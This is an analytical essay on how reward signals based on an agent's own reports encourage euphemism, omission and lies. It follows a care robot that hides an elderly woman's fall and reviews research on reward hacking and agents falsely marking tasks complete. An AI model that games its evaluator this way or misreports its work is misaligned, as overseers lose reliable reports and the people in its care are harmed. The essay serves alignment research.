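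Some of that drop may be justified, because a person can conceal something without lying about it. But the same participants read both versions, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the words' length, frequency and emotional tone. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were affected about as much as everyone else, although a sample of 38 could easily miss a moderate difference.

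Milder wording doesn't always lead to a more favorable judgment. In *“Special needs” is an ineffective euphemism*, Gernsbacher, Raimond and colleagues (2016) asked 530 adults to rank four people as possible roommates, students or colleagues. One person in each set was described as having "special needs", "a disability" or a named disability such as blindness, or was given no label. Participants viewed the person with "special needs" more negatively than the person with "a disability". They also associated "special needs" with a narrower range of conditions, mainly developmental ones, so they may have imagined a different situation when they read it.

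Familiar words may have little effect either way. Faunalytics' *Pork Or Pig?* describes two randomized trials with questions about eating either "pork" and "beef" or "pig" and "cow". Participants' reported consumption and agreement with statements about animal welfare did not differ significantly between the two wordings. Participants didn't evaluate a described event, so the trials are only weak evidence about scoring reports. Still, an agent that used mild terms at random would sometimes gain nothing or lose points. Training would favor whichever terms raised the score from its particular predictor.

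### How a predictor could learn the bias

Most of these experiments measured judgments of how wrong an action was, whereas a welfare predictor estimates how well people fared. If tone affects both judgments in a similar way, the predictor's training labels will be biased, and a predictor that fits them well will reproduce the bias.

The loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used makes this easy to calculate. Suppose that two descriptions are true in exactly the same states, and that a share p of workers prefers the softer one. If the training data contain many such comparisons, the average loss is lowest when

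U(soft) − U(plain) = log(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.5 the difference is zero, as it should be. With a modest bias of p = 0.6, the predictor learns to score the softer description 0.41 points higher. More data and a larger model would only bring the difference closer to 0.41.

A majority vote removes careless answers, but it amplifies any bias the workers share. In ETHICS, one worker ranked each pair, and the researchers kept it if a majority of seven others agreed. Suppose each of the eight independently prefers the softer description with probability 0.6. At least four of the seven will then choose it 71% of the time. The softer description is ranked first and kept in 42.6% of cases (0.6 × 0.71), and the plain one in 11.6% (0.4 × 0.29). The softer description therefore ranks first in 79% of the remaining pairs, and the learned difference rises from 0.41 to 1.30.

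This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for ETHICS. Workers there usually compared different events, and anyone shown two descriptions of the same event might notice that they are equivalent. The bias would more often enter when workers ranked a mildly worded accident above a bluntly worded one that was no worse. Nobody seems to have counted how often that happened.

The choice of labellers also matters. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that people without legal training rated a harmful act as morally worse when its description was gruesome rather than plain, while judges and attorneys rated both versions similarly. Experts who are used to separating facts from presentation might therefore provide better labels than crowd workers. Political loyalties can also affect the labels. Walker found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about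 political events when each group read descriptions in its own side's language.

Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, inherited systematic biases and cultural limitations from those labels, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) recount in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. That finding doesn't concern euphemisms in particular.

The usual accuracy tests won't show whether a predictor has learned this bias. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) compared language models with 132 people on a set of moral dilemmas, then changed the details and the tone. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react to the changes as people did. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its reactions to emotional language correlated fairly well with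 theirs (0.61). A predictor can therefore score high on the ETHICS test set and still be too sensitive to tone, or not sensitive enough.

### Models that judge sentiment and blame

In the closest existing experiment, Gavidia and colleagues took 1,382 web passages containing euphemisms and replaced each euphemism with its literal meaning. "Low-income kids", for example, became "poor kids". A sentiment model then estimated the probability that each passage was negative, neutral or positive. On average, the plain wording raised the negative score by 54.6% and lowered the positive score by 11.3%. A second model's offensiveness score rose by 30%.

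The sentiment model was a version of RoBERTa, which Hendrycks and colleagues also used to predict utility, so the ETHICS predictors would plausibly react similarly. But the percentages are relative changes. A rise in the negative score from 2% to 3.1% is an increase of about 55%, and so is a rise from 40% to 62%, though only the second would matter much. And a sentiment model is supposed to respond to tone, whereas a welfare predictor should do so only to the extent that tone is evidence of what happened.

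Newer experiments use language models as judges. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Like agents' reports, the posts describe the writers' own conduct. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided who was at fault. This produced 129,156 judgments of rewritten posts.

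| Type of change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Surface edits | 7.5% |
| Persuasive additions | 10.8% |
| Changes of narrative viewpoint | 24.3% |

The first figure doesn't show that wording hardly matters, because the surface edits were not euphemisms. The rewriting model removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. The judges also gave inconsistent verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases when they read an unchanged post several times, so an effect of 7.5% is within the noise.

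Changes of viewpoint had a much larger effect, but most of it seems to come from rewriting the post in a different style. The original posts were already in the first person, and rewriting them as first-person dilemmas without the forum's special vocabulary still changed 21.3% of the verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3%, so switching from "I" to "the main person" seems to add a smaller amount. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts, across all types of change, and found that every one preserved the original conflict, so style apparently changed the models' verdicts even when the relevant facts were the same.

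Verdicts changed most often in unclear cases. Rewriting the post changed 54% of the models' original verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault. An agent would probably gain the most from careful wording when the quality of the outcome is debatable, as with a "somewhat dissatisfied" customer, and less when it is clearer, as with a broken wrist.

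The persuasive additions had mixed results. Adding that other people blamed the writer increased the share of verdicts against the writer by 4.3 percentage points. Adding self-justification often backfired, and across all the posts it raised that share by 1.9 points. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was wrong. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the post ended instead with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

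Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models may have treated the defence as a sign that the writer had something to defend. That reaction is sensible, but it offers little protection against euphemisms, which don't look like excuses. Walker's participants considered mild descriptions largely truthful. The result also concerns arguments about blame, not claims of success. A confident closing statement can still sway evaluators of an agent's work.

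The wording of the developer's instructions had a larger effect than most changes to the posts. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of the verdicts on unedited posts. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the models a post without any instructions, the share of responses that blamed only the writer fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and many responses offered sympathy and advice instead. An agent can't usually change the evaluator's instructions, but an evaluator asked only to comment on a report may be much more lenient than one told to judge it.

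Vivid language can also shift models' judgments in the same direction as people's. Sauter and Schirmer used dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would prevent some harm, and added emotional descriptions of the suffering, such as "terrified screams". Most of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. The people in their survey shifted by about 10 points. By the same reasoning, mild descriptions should make suffering weigh less, though Sauter and Schirmer didn't test this.

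### Models that predict life satisfaction

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested something closer to a welfare predictor. They turned survey answers from 64,000 people in 64 countries into a short description of each person, with facts such as age, income, health and education. Four language models then estimated each person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. Unlike the ETHICS workers, these people were reporting on their own lives, so the researchers could compare each estimate with the person's own assessment.

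The models were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary statistical regression. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the survey data and tested it on the rest. Three of the four models predicted that satisfaction rises strongly with education, although the survey shows little or no such relationship after accounting for income, health and other factors. All four gave too little weight to how much freedom people felt they had. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models rely on how people talk about success, where education often comes up. If so, mentioning a new diploma in a report might raise a person's predicted satisfaction more than the diploma raised their actual satisfaction.

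The errors were largest for people who rated their satisfaction at 4 or below. Anyone using a predictor to detect harm would need it to be accurate for these people.

In another experiment, the researchers invented facts that no model could have already learned. They gave the models fabricated research papers, some of which claimed that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then added a clause to each description. Some clauses repeated one of these claims, and others described something in between that the papers never mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

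Predictions by GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama moved gradually from one end of this range to the other, although Llama's were more erratic. Reversing the claims in the papers reversed the pattern, and unrelated fabricated papers produced no such pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's predictions also shifted toward the papers' claims, but much less, and none of the shifts was statistically significant.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as reliance on surface similarity in place of conceptual understanding. That reading may be too harsh, since someone who believed the paper about unicorn voices could reasonably expect messages from mythical beings to have a similar effect. The experiment shows that what a model learns about one phrase can spread to similar phrases it has never seen, so an agent could get some of the bonus without finding the exact words that labellers liked. It doesn't show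 that models give high scores to any pleasant phrase, because the papers supplied the link between the phrases and satisfaction.

Claude may have reacted less because it judged strange evidence better, but it did not ignore what it read. When the researchers correctly told it that average life satisfaction is lower in Sub-Saharan Africa, its estimates for four countries there moved closer to the survey results. Its estimates for other regions also changed, including Latin America, which the statement hadn't mentioned.

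### Small changes that reverse the meaning

A predictor can also react too little to a change of words. Schröder and colleagues took 30 descriptions of moral or immoral acts and altered a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. Then 374 people and several language models rated how ethical each act was, from −4 to +4. Each person saw either the original or the altered descriptions. The table gives the average rating before and after the change for four of the items.

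| Original act | Altered act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner | Looking for its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection | Helping him into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

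Over all 30 items, the alterations changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Llama 3.1's ratings changed by 1.18 points, and those of a version trained on millions of responses from psychology experiments changed by 1.25. The models had mostly agreed with people about the original items, probably because similar sentences are common in their training data.

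Reacting too strongly to wording and missing a change in meaning are both reading errors, and they can have the same cause. A model that relies on familiar combinations of words will score "passed away" and "died" differently because people use them in different contexts, though the scores should be equal. It will also score "cross a busy intersection" and "into a busy intersection" almost alike, when they should be far apart, because nearly all the words are the same.

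An agent could exploit either mistake, by choosing gentler words for a bad outcome or by describing it accurately in a sentence that closely resembles a description of a good one. The human participants gave a positive average rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, so a hurried reviewer might miss such a sentence too.

### Whether capable models see through soft wording

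All the models in these experiments are older than those a developer would use at the end of 2026, and a more capable model might recognize a euphemism and ignore it. Some of the evidence supports this. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less than their predecessors to changes in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, although newer open models from Meta and DeepSeek reacted more. Claude barely followed the fabricated papers, and several models became more critical when a writer made excuses.

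Recognizing euphemisms has not been the main difficulty for some time, however. Lee and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa model to tell whether a phrase such as "between jobs" was euphemistic in a given passage. It reached an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.85 for vague terms and 0.79 for the others. The sentiment model whose scores shifted so much in Gavidia and colleagues' experiment belonged to the same family. Such a model can evidently learn to detect euphemisms, but if it is trained for another purpose, it won't necessarily learn to correct for them. Participants in Stanley and Neck's study also gave lenient ratings after being prompted to reinterpret the euphemisms in plain terms.

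Longer reasoning hasn't reliably fixed the problem either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models that reason at length before answering, and the models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format of the question varied. Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on.

Greater capability could be a disadvantage for a predictor trained on human ratings. If labellers prefer softer descriptions of equivalent events, the model that best predicts their choices is the one that has learned this preference most accurately. A capable general-purpose model prompted to estimate welfare from the facts alone has less of this problem and may well do better, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

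Reading error would be fairly easy to measure. A developer could write pairs of reports that contain the same facts and differ only in tone, such as the two fully detailed accounts of Mrs. Hale's fall, and score each report several times to see how much scores vary by chance. Any consistent difference within a pair beyond that variation would be reading error. The pairs should cover both minor and serious events, because a predictor might treat "fell" and "descended" alike when nobody was hurt but still score a broken wrist as less bad when the wording is softer. A second set, in which the softer version also omits a detail, would show how much an agent gains from vagueness beyond the effect of tone.

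## When true accounts leave things out

The robot's tea report contained no false sentences or soft wording, yet it scored as high as a lie about the fall. How much a reader should lower that score depends on what the reader infers from the missing facts. Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly with sellers rather than robots. In their models, called persuasion games, one party has information that another wants. The informed party can't lie but can withhold anything, and under certain conditions it gains nothing by withholding.

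### Why a seller who can't lie discloses everything

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, and buyers know that the seller knows. The seller may print the exact number on the box, print something true but vague such as "at least three apples", or leave the box blank. Grossman chose a monopolist who will never meet the buyers again, because such a seller has the strongest incentive to mislead.

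Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and buyers at first pay for 50, the average, when a box is blank.

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples gain by labelling their boxes. The blank boxes now hold between 0 and 50 apples, or 25 on average.
2. When buyers realize this, they pay for only 25 apples. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then gain by adding a label, and the average blank box holds 12.5.
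3. The same reasoning lowers the price of a blank box to 6 apples, then to 3, 1.5, 0.5 and finally 0.

By the end, every seller with at least one apple has labelled the box, so any unlabelled box is empty. Economists call this process unraveling, and it happens with vague labels too. A box labelled "at least six apples" must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven".

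Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general result, without arguing in rounds, about a salesman with several pieces of data on a product. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will never choose a report that makes buyers value the product below what the full data would justify. Buyers who understand how he chooses his reports value the product correctly on average, so if none of their valuations is too low, none can be too high either. Applied to welfare scores, this would mean that an agent could never gain by leaving something out.

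Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know or only forbid them to lie. If buyers reason as they do in his model, forbidding lies is enough. By the same logic, a developer who could stop an agent from writing anything false would not also need to demand complete reports.

That conclusion holds only if disclosure takes almost no time or money, the disclosed facts can be checked afterwards, and the reader knows that the sender has the information. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to ulcer research. Explaining the contribution to a patient might take four years of medical school, and the short version, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", is too vague to check.

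The reader must also assume the worst about whatever is missing, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". To do that, the reader has to notice that something is missing. Milgrom assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he admits that this assumption is extreme.

### Three readings of the tea report

To apply this to Mrs. Hale, suppose that half of her falls are mild, with a welfare of −4, and half are serious, with a welfare of −6. The average is still −5, and today's fall was a serious one. The robot can't lie, but on a day without a fall it may write "Mrs. Hale did not fall today", which scores +2. Three readers could interpret the tea report differently:

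| Reader | Assumption about a fall that the report doesn't mention | Score | Gain over the plain report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | There was no fall | +2 | 8 |
| Literal | A fall is as likely as on any other day | +0.6 | 6.6 |
| Skeptical | There was a fall, or the robot would have ruled it out | −5 | 1 |

The skeptical reader could also infer that a robot expecting −5 for the tea report would report a mild fall and get −4 instead, so only serious falls go unreported. The reader should then score the tea report −6, the same as the plain report, so the robot gains nothing by leaving out the fall.

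Which reader is right depends on the robot. The trusting reader is right if the robot mentions every fall, the literal reader if it writes about tea every evening regardless of what happened, and the skeptical reader if it writes about tea only when it has a fall to hide.

But the scores also affect which kind of robot the reader ends up with. With a literal reader, the robot gains 1.4 points on a good day by writing that there was no fall. If it does, the tea report comes only from days with falls, and a reader who learns the outcomes has reason to grow skeptical. With a trusting reader, the tea report already gets +2 on a good day, so ruling out a fall adds nothing and unraveling never starts. On bad days, the robot can then gain up to 8 points by writing about tea.

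The ETHICS scenarios left no facts out, so a predictor trained on them is likely to score any description as if it were complete. The workers who wrote the scenarios also had no stake in how pleasant they seemed, so the training data included no examples of writers with a reason to leave facts out. The predictor gives a description the same score whether its author is a disinterested stranger or the robot whose work is being scored.

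This argument rests on how the predictor is built, and no published experiment seems to have tested a welfare predictor on selective reports. A developer can tell a general-purpose language model who wrote a report and why, but the model may still not be skeptical enough, and people in a similar position often aren't.

### Experiments with people

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, whereas complete unraveling would have led them to reveal nearly everything. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what the senders had withheld.

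The senders seem to have known this and to have withheld bad news because they expected that to work. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

Even partial trust can stop the unraveling early. Suppose Grossman's buyers estimate that a blank box holds a number of apples midway between 50 and the true average for blank boxes. Sellers with up to 33 apples then leave their boxes blank. Those boxes hold 16.5 apples on average, but buyers pay for about 33, so in this illustration they overpay by a factor of two even though they are suspicious of blank boxes.

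Jin and colleagues found too little skepticism without repeated feedback. Feedback matters here because someone who buys a box of apples can open it and learn from a disappointment. A welfare predictor that scores thousands of reports without ever receiving the outcomes cannot learn this way, so the condition without feedback is more relevant to it.

### Do language models infer bad news from silence?

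To be skeptical about a missing fact, a model first has to recognize that the record may be incomplete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with questions about things a record doesn't mention. One example asks whether any paper at a conference had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The answer is no if the official index of all papers shows no such title, but "unknown" if the same list of titles is only the top 20 results of a keyword search.

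The researchers generated 2,500 pairs of this kind, on subjects such as drug contraindications and grant eligibility. Within each pair, the question and the listed facts were identical, and only the record's coverage differed. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers for three models. In each cell, the first figure is for a plain prompt, and the second is for a prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

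| Model | Answered "no" when the record didn't settle the question | Answered "unknown" when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 → 27.9 | 21.6 → 4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 → 12.4 | 11.8 → 7.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 → 24.8 | 0.9 → 4.9 |

Some records covered only part of what the question asked about, and the models had to infer this from the type of source. Even with the longer prompt, they wrongly answered "no" for 78% to 93% of these records. An agent's report usually belongs to this category, since selective reports are rarely labeled as selective.

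All three models made this error less often when told to answer "unknown" if in doubt than when given the rule alone, but they also answered "unknown" more often when the record was complete. Min and colleagues had the models write out what the question and the record each covered before deciding. The first mistake was most often in the description of the record.

These models often read the records too trustingly, though they are small and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. But the test only required them to answer "unknown", as a literal reader would. Nobody had compiled the records to make a good impression, so the test doesn't show whether a model would be suspicious of a writer with such a motive.

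*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) comes closer to that question with a strategic game called MixTalk. It pairs language models as senders and receivers of job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The sender knows all the facts and decides which to mention. The receiver can check some of the claims on a limited budget, then estimates every fact, including those the sender left out.

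Mahmud and colleagues define pessimism as how far the receiver's estimates for the missing facts fall below the usual averages for those facts. A literal reader would score zero, a skeptical reader would have a positive score and a trusting reader a negative one.

Being pessimistic about a missing fact doesn't guarantee a good overall judgment. In an example that Mahmud and colleagues use to explain the game, an insurance claimant reports a lab test but leaves out the patient's risk factors to make the symptoms more persuasive. The receiver becomes pessimistic about the risk factors but also wrongly takes their absence as a sign of severe symptoms, so it judges the claim too favorably.

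In the tournaments, models that were good senders were often poor receivers, and vice versa. So a model that can write a persuasive selective report may not be able to recognize one. Receivers became harder to mislead when the researchers gave them a summary of strategies from earlier games. This resembles the finding that people are too trusting when they lack repeated feedback, although the summary also contained advice that a player wouldn't necessarily get from experience.

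### Noticing that something is missing

Omissions may be hard to catch even when the evaluator also has a full record of what happened. Medical notes are a good test of this. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and they can leave things out without any motive to do so. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions accounted for 54% to 86% of all errors in three published audits of such notes.

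Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes in which one note was correct and the other had a single error. They made the error by removing a fact in 298 pairs and by adding or changing one in the other 202. They gave a language model each note with the transcript of the consultation, using eight versions of the instructions and scoring method. They measured how often the flawed note scored below the correct one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.50.

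The eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or changed facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing facts. On single notes, the two versions that required a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the perfect ones. Human reviewers may not have the same weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements.

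Fox and colleagues think that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing to examine, because an omission leaves no text. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes didn't make detection usable. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Neither worked well when the missing fact appeared in another section of the note.

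*AbsenceBench* (2025) reports that models show a related weakness in a simpler task, identifying text removed from a document. They did worse when less was missing, so a report that leaves out one crucial event may be harder to catch than one that leaves out many. Inserting a placeholder wherever text was missing helped considerably. An evaluator can't do this without knowing where the gaps are, but a developer could give the agent a form with a field for falls, and an empty field would be easy to spot.

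These results undermine the assumption that readers can detect withholding. In Milgrom's model, the buyer always detects when the salesman withholds information. Language models often miss omissions even when they are given the transcript, and a welfare predictor that reads only the report has no transcript to compare it with.

### Honest brevity and honest ignorance

A developer could try to make the predictor skeptical, for instance by training it on reports that agents had reason to slant, with scores based on the real outcomes. One objection is that a skeptical predictor penalizes agents that have done nothing wrong. If Mrs. Hale has a pleasant day and the robot writes only about tea, the predictor scores the report −5, even though her welfare was +2.

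The robot can avoid this for a single foreseeable harm by adding one sentence to report that there was no fall. But it can't list everything that didn't go wrong. Mrs. Hale also wasn't scalded, took the right pills and received no calls from swindlers. Each extra sentence takes time to read, and *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) lists burdens of this kind among the reasons for incomplete unraveling.

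Suppose, in the apple example, that printing a label costs as much as five apples. Sellers with ten apples or fewer then gain nothing from a label, and blank boxes hold five apples on average. Buyers should still treat a blank box as bad news, but they shouldn't assume it is empty. Similarly, a reader should be less suspicious when a report leaves out a remote possibility than when it leaves out something the agent could easily have mentioned.

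Strict length limits cause a different problem. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, fewer than the salesman has. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favorable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If the salesman reports fewer facts than the buyer can take in, the buyer assumes the worst about the rest.

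Suppose the robot may report three things each evening. It might choose the tea, a neighbor's visit and a good night's sleep. A skeptical reader would conclude that the rest of the day was no better than these, but couldn't tell whether it included a fall or was only dull. Milgrom's model assumes that the facts are independent and all of the same kind. The events of a day are not, but the incentive to fill a short report with good news is the same. A developer who wants short reports should therefore specify what they must cover instead of letting the agent choose.

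Agents that don't know the missing fact are a harder case. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes this literature's common finding that unraveling fails when readers are unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove a lack of it.

Suppose that the robot's fall sensor fails at random on 10% of days and that the robot can't prove it. On those days it doesn't know whether Mrs. Hale fell, so it writes about tea. It also writes about tea when the sensor works and detects a fall, which happens on 18% of days. The average welfare over all these days is

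(0.10 × 0.6 + 0.18 × (−5)) / 0.28 = −3

A skeptical reader who knows these frequencies should therefore score the tea report at −3. That is too low for the days with a broken sensor, which average +0.6, and too high for the days with a fall. Admitting a mild fall would score only −4, so the robot no longer has a reason to report even those, and occasional sensor failures are enough to hide every fall.

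If the robot can attach a log showing that the sensor failed, the reader can score those days separately at +0.6. A tea report without such a log then once again points to a fall, and the unraveling resumes. The log has to come from a source the robot can't edit.

Without a log, the robot also has a reason to guess. On a day with a broken sensor, it gets −3 for the tea report and +2 for writing that Mrs. Hale did not fall. That statement would be true four times out of five, but it would be an overclaim because the robot's records wouldn't support it. A robot that knows about a serious fall has a similar reason to lie. Skepticism reduces what it can gain from the tea report, but writing that she did not fall still scores 8 points more than the truth with all three readers. Persuasion games avoid this problem by assuming that the sender can't lie. MixTalk discourages lying by penalizing a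 sender when a reliable check contradicts one of its claims. A developer who makes a predictor skeptical about omissions would need some comparable way to catch false statements.

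## What training on reports rewards

When nobody catches false statements, training can lead an agent to send flattering reports even if the agent doesn't understand the welfare predictor or intend to deceive anyone.

### Four premises

The argument assumes that:

1. The reward depends only on the text of the report.
2. The agent writes the report.
3. The agent can send the same reports whatever happened.
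4. Training finds policies with high reward.

Let d* be the highest-scoring report the agent could write. The agent can send d* in every world state s and earn U(d*), the maximum possible reward. This reward doesn't depend on the welfare W(s), so it gives the agent no reason to improve welfare.

Suppose Mrs. Hale's robot could cut the share of days on which she falls from 20% to 10% by walking her to the bathroom every morning. If the robot always reported falls honestly, the walk would raise its average score from 0.6 to 1.3 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−5)), so training would favor it. If the robot writes "Mrs. Hale did not fall today" every evening, it gets +2 whether or not she falls, so the walk doesn't raise its score. Even a tiny penalty for using time or battery power would then lead training to favor staying in the corner.

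The argument holds even for a predictor that reads reports perfectly, but it doesn't prove that the agent will act badly. Developers usually train an agent on several things, and other training may have taught the robot to look after people.

The way developers assign rewards can make the problem worse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that training often gives one reward for a whole episode, so a convincing report can reinforce the poor work before it. A report that admits to covering only part of a task may also get a lower rating than one that claims to cover everything, in which case training penalizes the admission.

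A developer can make the premise that the agent writes the report false, for instance by having a nurse write it, but this takes the nurse's time. The other premises can fail even when the agent writes its own reports.

### When some claims can be checked

If someone compares reports with the facts, the reward no longer depends on the text alone. After a serious fall, the honest report scores −6 and an undetected lie scores +2. Suppose checks catch a share q of such lies, and a detected lie scores −10. Lying then scores 2(1 − q) − 10q on average, which is less than −6 only if checks catch more than two thirds of the lies. If a detected lie scores −30, catching more than a quarter is enough. Occasional checks can therefore deter lying if the penalty is large, but only for claims that someone can check.

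Many claims can be checked in only one direction. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that reads a short program and either calls it correct, or calls it buggy and gives a counterexample, an input on which the program should fail. Running the program can confirm a counterexample, but passing some tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. The model therefore gets a reward of b for answering "correct", without any check, and r for answering "buggy" if its counterexample works. On a buggy program, a model whose counterexamples work with probability p gets an average of pr if it honestly answers "buggy", and always gets b if it bluffs by answering "correct". The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest through training if pr/b is greater than 1.

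Experiments tested this on two code models, logic puzzles with a similar structure, and school math problems where "I don't know" earned a guaranteed reward. Honesty counted as collapsed if the model ended a run giving an honest verdict on 20% or less of the relevant items. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Runs below 1 usually did, although some just below it avoided collapse because the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough. One code model began with p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

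Rewarding honesty much more than that backfired. At a ratio of 3, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In one version of the logic puzzles, a model stopped giving the right answer, but the researchers could still read it from the model's internal activations, so training had changed the model's response without erasing that information.

A welfare predictor's rewards are on the wrong side of this threshold. An outsider can easily confirm a broken wrist but may have trouble confirming that nobody fell, yet the predictor scores the report of the fall 8 points lower. Even a robot that could always prove its bad news would gain by keeping quiet. The comparison isn't exact, because admitting a fall doesn't take skill the way finding a bug does.

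### Reports that must be true but can be selective

In a milder case, checks stop the agent from writing anything false, but it can still choose which true sentences to include. The reports it can write then depend on what happened, so a better day can allow a better report. How much this helps depends on the reader. The table uses the three readers of the tea report and assumes the skeptical one has worked out that the agent omits only serious falls.

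| Reader | Best true report after a serious fall | Best true report without a fall | Reward for preventing the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Literal | +0.6 | +2 | 1.4 |
| Skeptical | −6 | +2 | 8 |

Preventing the fall raises Mrs. Hale's welfare by 8 points. With a skeptical reader, it also raises the robot's reward by 8 points. With a literal reader, the reward rises by less than a fifth of that. With a trusting reader, the robot has no more reason to prevent the fall than it would if it could lie.

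A ban on false statements also gives the robot a reason to bring about events that sound pleasant, because it can't report ones that never happened. Suppose it has time either to walk Mrs. Hale to the bathroom, which raises her average welfare by 0.7, or to set up a video call with her grandson, which raises it by 0.3. A trusting reader gives +3 to "Mrs. Hale had a long video call with her grandson" and +2 to the best report after the walk, so the robot will set up the call. Mrs. Hale is better off than if the robot had invented a call, but the walk would have done her more good.

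### How far training goes

The easiest premise to doubt is that training finds high-reward policies. Developers usually train a language model to be honest before they turn it into an agent, and they often limit how much later training can change it.

A common limit is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. For a fixed situation s, the policy with the highest average score after the penalty is

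π(d | s) ∝ π₀(d | s) × exp(U(d) / β)

where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose that after a serious fall the starting robot lies 1% of the time and otherwise sends the plain report. The lie scores 8 points more, so full training multiplies the odds of lying by exp(8/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 36% |
| 1 | 2,981 | 97% |

A strong penalty preserves most of the robot's honesty, but no value of β makes the robot lie less than it did at the start. The penalty also limits useful changes. With β = 4, scoring 0.7 points more than the alternative multiplies a behavior's odds by only 1.2.

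Limited exploration also protects against lying, because training can't reinforce a lie that the agent never tells. In one common method, the agent responds to each prompt several times, and training reinforces the responses that score above the group's average. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the average push between two possible answers is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the probability of one of them. If the robot writes eight reports for each bad day and lies 1% of the time, about 8% of the groups contain a lie, which gives a long training run plenty to reinforce. If it lies once in 10,000 reports, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a lie. But the formula also implies that a robot that has learned to always lie gets no push back toward honesty, since all its reports in a group are lies.

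An agent that revises its work after feedback can find lies that single attempts almost never produce. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024), models could get a high reward only by editing a checklist to show unfinished research tasks as finished. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did in 2% of runs when the researchers showed it its reward and asked it to reflect before trying again. Other models of the time did so in up to 97% of runs. Honest work couldn't earn the high reward, so these rates don't show how often a model would cheat if it could succeed honestly.

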